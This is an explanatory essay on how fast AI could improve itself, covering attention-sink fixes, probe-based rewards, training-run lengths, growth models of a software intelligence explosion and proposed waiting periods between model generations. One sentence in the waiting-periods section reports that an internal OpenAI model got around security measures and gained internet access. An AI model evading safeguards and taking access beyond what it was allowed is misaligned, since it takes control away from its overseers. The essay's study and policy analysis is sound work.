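A head's attention to the available tokens has to add up to 100%, even when none of them is useful. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys many changes to architectures and training proposed in response, including gates and new ways of dividing up attention.

The best-known gate came mainly from a search. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. The best one multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, so it can switch the head off. These are results for models with 15 billion parameters, where lower perplexity is better:

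| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 6.026 |
| On each head's output | 4.8 | 5.761 |
| On the values | 29.7 | 5.820 |
| On each head's output, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 5.900 |

The gate on the values achieved 78% of the best gate's improvement while leaving much of the sink in place. The gate that never goes below 0.5 hardly changed the sink and still achieved almost half of that improvement. Removing the sink therefore can't explain most of the gain. Qiu and colleagues think the gate helps by making the calculation less linear and filtering out irrelevant information, but they came up with this explanation after testing the variants.

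Peng and colleagues instead started from an explanation of how the first token becomes an attention sink. It can attend only to itself, so its hidden state doesn't get mixed with those of other tokens. The next parts of the network detect this and amplify it into a strong, nearly constant signal that attention heads can use as a sink. The researchers made this easier by reserving some of the numbers in the hidden state for the first token and the rest for all other tokens.

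This strengthened the sink, yet it helped about as much as gating. In one-billion-parameter models, the average score on five tests was 52.26% with the standard design, 54.55% with gating and 54.60% with the stronger sink. Both changes may help by giving attention heads a good way to do nothing, either by switching off their output or by reading from an uninformative token. With five times as much training data, gating helped less, while the stronger sink remained effective.

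Peng and colleagues used the explanation to find a useful change, but a search had already found one about as good. Ordinary tuning also helped, as raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0005 improved the standard design by 1.8 points. Both changes still added about 1.9 points at the higher rate.

Other results suggest that the sink itself may not be the problem. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), training a small model to predict only the final answer, instead of every token, cut attention on the first token from 31.6% to 4.9% but hardly changed the model's ability to recall information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that gating an image model removed the sinks that let heads do nothing, but it increased the sinks that spread shared information. *A Mechanistic Account of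 Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise in different ways in different architectures, so a fix for one architecture may not work in another.

### Using interpretability during training

Some companies want to use interpretability to control what a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as expensive guessing and checking. The company wants to split each gradient into parts with recognisable meanings and choose which parts the model should learn. For example, maths solutions written in pirate slang teach a model both maths and slang, but a developer may want only the maths. Goodfire says that simply deleting the slang direction from the gradient fails because the model learns the slang another way. The company expects gradient descent to remain the main way to build networks and does not plan to write them by hand.

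In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire researchers Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) measured one application of interpretability, training Google's Gemma-3-12B to invent fewer facts. A stronger model with web search checked claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes, small networks that read Gemma's hidden states, to predict the stronger model's verdicts. During reinforcement learning, the probes rewarded Gemma for correcting or withdrawing doubtful claims. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of Gemma, so that Gemma couldn't earn rewards just by changing its own hidden states.

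The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from Gemma making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from fixing errors, and 35 from placing the corrections in the text, which led Gemma to make fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. The same monitoring and corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 31% without the training, so training was responsible for only part of the gain.

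The probes made training much cheaper. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using the stronger model with web search. The probes were also better than Gemma at judging its corrections. When each was used to choose the best of 256 attempts at a correction, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. The probes' success showed that the hidden states contained useful information about whether a correction was right, but not how Gemma computed that information. These gains therefore required far less than a complete explanation of the network.

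## How long each generation takes to train

Each of Qwen3.5-27B's attempts to edit its own weights took about three hours. An AI that trains a successor has to wait much longer before the successor can help design the next model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the training of a leading model at about three months and the time between leading models at one to two years.

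### The parts of a generation

Developers begin with experiments on small networks, which take minutes to days. Karpathy's agent trained each network for five minutes, but a search of many such runs takes longer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by AI agents to find a better optimiser for a small language model. The most successful attempt, which used Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap to the human record in nearly nine days.

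Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, while their training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Most of the growth in compute therefore came from more and better chips.

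Reinforcement learning follows, and developers can repeat it many times on the same pretrained network. Then they evaluate the model and may release it. A model can help with research before its release, as soon as the company lets its staff use it. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic had internal models from August, September and November 2026 that it had not released by early December. These dates suggest that training runs now overlap or take less than three months.

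### From operations to days

The length of a run depends on how much computation it needs and how fast the chips get through it:

run time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 chips, each with a speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%:

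10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

A recipe ten times as efficient would need 10²⁶ operations for the same result and finish in about 29 days. These are round numbers for illustration, and so is the last column of this table, which puts real runs on the same imaginary cluster:

| Run | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pretraining | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |
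| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 29 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 |

Grok 4 is the largest run in Epoch AI's published summary. The Claude figure comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who added that many of the models used far less. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there notes that the largest Claude models may have used more.

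Tenfold gains in efficiency do happen. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4-Pro at predicting unseen code with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's run would take about 80 minutes on the imaginary cluster according to the formula, but much longer in practice, because a run that small can't keep 100,000 chips busy.

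A developer can use a gain in efficiency to finish training sooner or to train a stronger model in the same time, but can't use the full gain for both.

### Why laboratories don't train for years

A longer run on a fixed set of chips allows more training. But Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that a very long run gives worse results than one that starts later with better chips and training methods.

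Suppose a model has to be ready by a certain date, and the useful training a developer gets per dollar and day grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length L has to start L before the deadline, so its chips and recipe are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those available at the deadline. The total useful training is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

As the run gets longer, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length, L = 1/g.

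In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that each year better recipes make training 3 times as efficient and better chips do 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. The rate g is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 per year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. If a run of that length and an 18-month run end on the same day, the shorter one starts 9.4 months later, when each dollar buys about three times as much useful training. It lasts 48% as long but gets 43% more useful training done.

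The exact length matters little near the optimum. A run of 6 or 12 months achieves 94% as much as one of the optimal length, while a run of 3 months achieves 67%. The argument therefore explains why nobody trains for 3 years, but not why many runs have lasted about 3 months. In a reply to *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a defender of the argument suggests that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

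Sevilla and colleagues also considered growing budgets, which give developers another reason to wait before starting a run. Including this factor cut the best run length to 6.5 months. Epoch AI now gives it less weight, because developers can probably add newly bought chips to a run that has already started.

If AI speeds up the search for better recipes, the best length falls. Keeping the rate for chips fixed gives these lengths:

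| Yearly gain from better recipes | Best run length |
|---|---|
| none | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
| 10-fold, Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 4.6 months |
| doubling every month | 6 weeks |

Forethought uses the last rate in a scenario where AI does all AI research. At that rate, the best length for a run would be about six weeks, and a three-month run would get about a third less done. The rate may already have risen. METR estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). It's unclear how much of that speedup came from better recipes, and the models' measured capabilities haven't accelerated as much.

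The calculation finds the strongest model for a given date. A developer whose models help design their successors may prefer even shorter runs, because each finished model can speed up the work on the next.

### What more chips can't speed up

To shorten a run without changing the recipe, a developer has to divide the work among more chips. Much of it divides easily, because different chips can process different texts. But each gradient step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps have to happen in order.

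Training on 32 trillion tokens in batches of 64 million takes 500,000 steps. At five seconds per step, the run takes 29 days. A developer can shorten it only by using fewer steps or making each step faster.

A larger batch reduces the number of steps, but with diminishing returns. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all possible training text, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once the noise is small, removing more of it hardly improves the step. In a simple model, a step with batch size B makes this fraction of the progress that a noise-free gradient would allow:

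B/(B + B₀)

At batch size B₀, noise reduces the progress of each training step to 50% of what it would be without noise. Increasing the batch size to 10B₀ raises this to 91%. Using ten times as many chips to process the larger batch would therefore finish the run only 1.8 times as fast, and the run would process 5.5 times as many tokens.

Each step also has a minimum duration. The chips compute the layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and must exchange results before the next step can begin. Splitting a layer among more chips gives each chip less arithmetic but usually requires more communication between them.

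Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up because a model writes its answers one token at a time. If an attempt at a long task takes a million tokens and the model writes 100 per second, the attempt lasts 2.8 hours. With 500 rounds of attempts, each starting from the weights that the last round produced, training takes at least 58 days. More chips allow more attempts at once, but each attempt still takes 2.8 hours. A developer can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from answers produced with slightly outdated weights. If the task includes running an experiment, the model also has to wait for the result.

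Writing answers also leaves chips idle more often. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) bases its cost estimates on an assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. If utilisation falls from 40% to 10%, the same number of operations takes four times as long.

Evaluation also has a minimum duration, since a test that gives a model a week to work takes a week. That minimum may increase. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang expects more capable models to have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as faults that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.

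### Starting from an existing network

The simplest alternative to training a successor from random weights is to continue training the old network with new data or more reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI likewise built several generations on GPT-4o. If pretraining takes 90 days and the later stages take 30, skipping pretraining cuts a generation's training from 120 days to 30.

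Continued training also weakens the case for short runs, because that case assumes the recipe is fixed when a run begins. Developers regularly save a network's weights during training, and one commenter on *The longest training run* points out that they can resume from a saved checkpoint with an improved learning method. New data and a new optimiser are fairly easy to introduce this way, but a new architecture is harder because the old weights may not fit it.

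If the new architecture is just a larger version of the old one, the developer can grow the old network. In the six-weight network, the developer can add a copy of the second middle unit with the same incoming weights, then replace the output weight of −1 with −0.5 for each copy. The two copies still lower the output by 1.5, so the output remains 0.5. Identical copies would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the developer also changes one of them slightly. Training then continues with a larger network that already works as well as the small one. Mi:dm 2.0's developers did something similar when they copied whole layers.

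Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's behaviour without copying its weights, so the two can have different architectures. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that came next. Since the teacher has to be the stronger model, distillation is most useful for turning a large, slow model into a fast one, which could then complete more attempts per day in reinforcement learning.

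None of these methods eliminates the need for new pretraining runs. A fault from pretraining may survive further training, and a better architecture may justify training a new model from scratch.

### Compute for experiments

Even if the final training run were instant, developers would still need compute for experiments to find out which training recipe to use. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as a separate limit on self-improvement, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once.

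This limit is large. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training of released models with all their spending on compute for research and development:

| Company | Compute spending | Share for final training runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 |

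The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain and measure money instead of operations. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations than of the spending, because failed jobs and waiting between runs leave chips idle.

With OpenAI's split, making only the final run ten times cheaper would save less than 9% of the total. The rest of the budget, a little over nine times the cost of the final run, would pay for about 940 experiments that each cost 1% as much as the final run, or about 94 that each cost 10% as much. An AI that thinks of ideas ten times as fast can't test them all at that scale unless the experiments get cheaper. A more efficient recipe makes them cheaper, but testing improvements that appear only at scale still requires large runs.

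Developers can save some compute by stopping bad runs early. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning will add.

### Proposed waiting periods

Governments could also require a wait between generations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities should not help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

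Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, to improve the model's safeguards, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained access to the internet.

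In annawang's version, the developer files a fingerprint of a checkpoint's weights with an auditor and may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing, for 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later. The developer could still continue training the checkpoint during the wait, because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

Research can continue with the previous model during the wait. If it all stopped, a 60-day wait would lengthen a 90-day generation to 150 days. A 29-day generation would take 89 days, about three times as long, so the wait would matter more as training got faster. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.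 The estimated delay is about two weeks for a 14-day wait, and only two or three days for Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, because Anthropic's other research continues.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's organisation and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates depend heavily on how fast AI would otherwise improve itself.

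Amodei's proposal depends on what a model can do, so it would presumably also apply to a model made significantly more capable by direct editing. The editing would then take far less time than the wait.

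## The pace of improvement each route allows

A three-hour editing session fits 800 times into a 100-day training run. Short cycles only lead to fast progress if they keep producing gains, however, so the time per cycle is just one of four quantities to compare:

| | Direct editing | Successor training |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | Hours | Weeks or months for a large model |
| Gain per cycle | 1.4 points on average and 6.6 at best, in the 27B model's eight sessions | A severalfold cut each year in the compute needed for a given ability |
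| Ceiling | About 86% on the same problems, unless an edit improves the reasoning itself | Unknown, and gains have kept accumulating |
| Does a gain make the next one easier? | Untested in the 27B model, with weak evidence against it in a smaller one | AI already speeds up the research, but perhaps not enough to sustain an acceleration |

Nobody knows whether the gains from editing would add up over repeated sessions, because Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights. If the gains did add up, at 1.4 points per session and eight sessions a day, Qwen3.5-27B would go from 57.2% to 86% in under three days.

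One improvement can make the next one easier, or it can make it arrive sooner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls the first effect recursive gain, where the successor that an AI helps to build needs less work for an improvement of similar size, or achieves more with the same resources. Progress can also speed up while each improvement takes more work. For example, if the next improvement needs 1.4 times as much work but the new model works twice as fast, it takes 0.7 times as long as the previous one.

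### Closing part of a fixed gap

Suppose each edit closes a share s of whatever remains of a gap G. After n edits, the total gain is

G × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

which never exceeds G. For the 27B model, G is the 28.8 points between 57.2% and 86%, and its best edit closed 23% of that. If every edit did as well and built on the one before, the results would be:

| Edits | Hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
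| 1 | 3 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 68.9 |
| 5 | 15 | 78.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 83.9 |
| 20 | 60 | 85.8 |

An editor ten times as fast would reach 85.8% in six hours and then have almost nothing left to gain.

The calculation is too optimistic because it treats every edit as equal to the best of eight, when five of the eight sessions ended without an edit. It may also be too pessimistic because it keeps the gap fixed, whereas an edit that improved the model's reasoning would raise the 86%, and new tasks may expose other faults that an edit can fix.

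Accuracy can also understate progress, because it can't exceed 100%. If there were no lower ceiling and each edit removed 23% of the remaining errors, accuracy would approach 100%, but the average number of problems between errors would grow by 30% with every edit, without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses a similar example to show that one measure of an AI can go to infinity while another only reaches 100%. For the 27B model, though, the 86% ceiling isn't just an artefact of the scale, since finishing an answer doesn't help if the answer is wrong.

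### Generations that get shorter

Now suppose that the first generation of successor training takes 100 days and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before:

100 + 70 + 49 + 34.3 + … = 100/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 333 days

Infinitely many generations fit into 333 days. The tenth generation takes four days and ends on day 324. The twentieth takes less than three hours and the thirtieth less than five minutes.

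Nobody could train and test a large model in five minutes, because gradient steps have to happen in order and tests take time. If each generation takes at least ten days, the developer finishes nine generations by day 326 and 49 by the end of the second year. That is still very fast, but the number finished by any given date is finite.

The calculation also doesn't explain why each training run would be shorter than the last. A recipe 1.43 times as efficient cuts a run by 30%, but if the whole gain goes into speed, the new model is no better than the previous one. If efficiency instead doubles every generation, a factor of 1.43 can shorten the run and the remaining factor of 1.4 can make the model more capable. The researchers, human or AI, would then have to find each doubling in 30% less time than the last.

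A developer could instead spend every gain on bigger models. Each run would then take 100 days, so only three would be finished by day 333, ten would take 1,000 days, and the total time would grow without limit as generations are added. This schedule is unrealistically slow, because a developer can shorten some runs and enlarge others, and can work on the next recipe while the current model trains. Progress need not be slow even if run length stays constant, since ten doublings of efficiency are worth about a thousandfold increase in training compute.

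Ord proves a general rule that capability reaches infinity by some finite date only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Editing with a fixed gap fails because its total gain is finite, and runs of constant length fail because their total time is infinite. Making each cycle shorter isn't always enough. If generation n takes 100/n days (100, 50, 33, 25 and so on), the first thousand generations take about 749 days, but the total time still grows without limit.

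Ord doesn't expect anything to actually become infinite. The rule matters because models that treat improvement as continuous leave out the time a cycle takes, so they predict an explosion too readily. Ord thinks growth will more likely speed up while AI shortens the cycle, then become steadily exponential once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally plateau.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a model in which an improvement helps research only after a fixed delay for training and deployment. Any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in finite time, but growth can still be extreme. If the returns to research are high enough, the exponent of the AI's capability is eventually multiplied by the same factor over each delay period. With a factor of 1.2 and a delay of 100 days, a thousandfold improvement (10³) becomes about 4,000-fold (10^3.6)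 after 100 days and 21,000-fold (10^4.32) after 200.

### How much retraining slows an acceleration

Tom Davidson examined this delay for Forethought in March 2025, in a note that asks whether the need to retrain would block a software intelligence explosion. This means accelerating AI progress driven by AI improving AI software, with the stock of chips held fixed. The analysis starts from a standard growth model in economics. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same kind of model, in which A is the quality of the software and

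growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Better software provides more AI labour for research. λ measures how much extra progress that labour brings, after accounting for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Davidson's median estimate was that software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, which makes λ − β equal to 0.2. This leaves out training time. To double the overall pace, a developer must find improvements twice as fast and train in half the time. Five doublings make research twice as fast, and the developer uses a sixth to halve the training run. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about six doublings instead of five to become twice as fast.

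These doublings, like the generations above, each take less time than the last. If the first takes a month, infinitely many fit into 7.7 months when the pace doubles every five doublings, and into 9.2 months when it doubles every six. Retraining therefore delays the explosion by about 20%. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining would make it double with every two.

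Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models, which start when AI has just taken over all AI research. In the version with retraining, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to training the AI further. These are the months until software quality becomes infinite in the model:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
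|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when training runs start at 100 days, and about twice as long when they start at 30. The delay is much greater than 20% because the spreadsheets begin with a sudden jump, in which software improves about ten times as fast as it did in 2025 but training runs are no shorter. At that pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks, so a training recipe would be nearly three years out of date by the end of a 100-day run. If AI takes over research gradually, developers can shorten their runs along the way, and the 20% figure becomes more plausible.

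These models are rough. The note's text gives 100-fold growth in the AI's effective training compute over 200 days, while its table shows 13-fold. The retraining version also assumes each training run builds on what the AI has already learned, so starting from random weights each time could take longer. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely with three-month training runs, but much more plausible if runs had shrunk to a month or less by the time AI took over the research.

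Software can improve only until it reaches a ceiling. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) guesses that training could become from a million to ten thousand trillion times as efficient after AI takes over AI research. It gives a 60% chance that software improvements alone would pack at least three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years. A version of its model that included retraining led to the same broad conclusion. The ceiling is largely guesswork, and developers have already made some of the easiest gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that can be made only once, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data.

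### Whether compute for experiments runs short

Davidson's growth model assumes that adding more AI researchers keeps producing better training recipes, even if the number of chips for experiments is fixed. Whether a shortage of compute stops an acceleration depends on how far careful thinking can substitute for compute. Researchers who choose their experiments carefully might learn as much from a few small ones as they would otherwise learn from many large ones.

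Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Take a lab with one unit of compute and one of labour, both equally important. This is how much research it gets done if labour grows while compute stays the same:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the labour | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times the labour | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is below 1, even infinitely many AI researchers could at most double the lab's output in this example. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have produced one. If σ is above 1, scarce compute slows progress but needn't stop it from accelerating.

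In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ, which describes how easily compute can substitute for researchers, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying a lot more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

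But experiments also have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how compute is measured. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, either estimate could be wrong.

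Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that progress would be limited by how much research can be done in parallel, even with plenty of chips. Each experiment has steps that must happen in order, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Methods of dividing up work, such as teams of AI agents, are a technology that can also improve. If these methods improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of a singularity hold. If they improve more slowly, the singularity comes later, and if they improve too slowly, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

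A shortage of good training data would have a milder effect, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Once AI surpasses human experts, it can no longer improve by learning from their work and has to create better data itself. That might make each generation take 50% longer, but each could still be shorter than the last. In the example with a ratio of 0.7, the generations would take 150 days, 105 days, 73.5 days and so on, for a total of 500 days instead of 333.

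The same analysis gives more weight to recipe improvements that work only at large scale. If holding training compute fixed halved the rate of algorithmic progress, it would also halve r, the ratio of λ to β after an adjustment for scarce compute. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, so halving it to 0.6 would make progress slow down instead.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to avoid having to settle how compute and labour combine. They asked how much more productive research becomes when the AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, the following product must exceed 1:

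(return to research) × (research gain per point) × (points gained from better recipes)

They set the return to research at 1, because recipe efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, so doubling a recipe's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The research gain per point must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after a rise of 16 points since the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about a fourfold gain. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but research would have to become about twice as productive to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

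The 9% is probably too high for the period it covers, because the engineers' estimate was probably inflated and coding is only part of research. But it is an average, and AI became much more useful during that period, so the latest models may add more per point. The staff's later estimate of 12 times, though equally informal, also suggests this. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI had become much more valuable to its researchers, but also that research inputs were growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research.

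Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in a METR note also called *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They considered shortages of data, compute and experiments, and the possibility that AI might improve only at certain kinds of research, but didn't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming. The calculation is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October, because AI can double the pace of research once without each gain being large enough to cause the next.

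A lab could test the competing claims directly by giving some teams more AI labour and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers to estimate how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Edits and fine-tuning between large runs

Developers can use both routes by training a large model every few months and improving it in the meantime with edits, fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning.

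Suppose the next model needs 100 days of research followed by a 100-day training run. During the first ten days of research, the current model is fine-tuned, and it then speeds up the research by 20%. The remaining 90 days of work take 75, so the next model arrives after 185 days instead of 200. If an edit to the weights achieved the same gain in three hours, the next model would arrive after about 183 days, less than two days sooner, even though the update itself took almost ten days less. If the edit sped up research by only 5%, the next model would arrive after about 195 days, later than with fine-tuning.

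The size of the gain from an edit matters more than how quickly the edit can be made, unless edits compound. If each three-hour edit made research 1% faster, 100 edits would make it 2.7 times as fast in under two weeks. No experiment has shown anything like this. Even if an edit made the research instantaneous, the 100-day run would remain, so quick updates can at most halve the wait in this example.

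Further training of an existing network can shorten the wait more, because it replaces some of the large runs. If pretraining takes 90 days and the later stages take 30, four complete generations take 480 days, an average of 120 days per new model. Repeating only the later stages for the last three generations cuts the total to 210 days and the average to about 53. This works as long as the later stages keep producing large gains from the same pretrained network.

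Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly, since they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. A new large training run could allow further gains, because the new network may have new faults to repair, but better training may also leave fewer faults. GPT-6 Astra's edits raised the 0.8B Qwen model's scores by tens of points and the 9B model's by at most 3.

No published model covers this mixture directly, but Davidson's spreadsheets give a rough range. The version without retraining assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, which is possible for better prompts and tools and perhaps for fine-tuning, while the version with retraining assumes that every improvement requires more training first. If the pace doubles every three doublings of software and training runs start at 100 days, the range is 5 to 16 months. The result would be close to 5 months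 only if quick updates could deliver most of the gains that now come from large runs. Direct editing has so far mainly helped models finish answers they could already work out, so any time saved would have to come mostly from further training and from software that runs the same model at lower cost.
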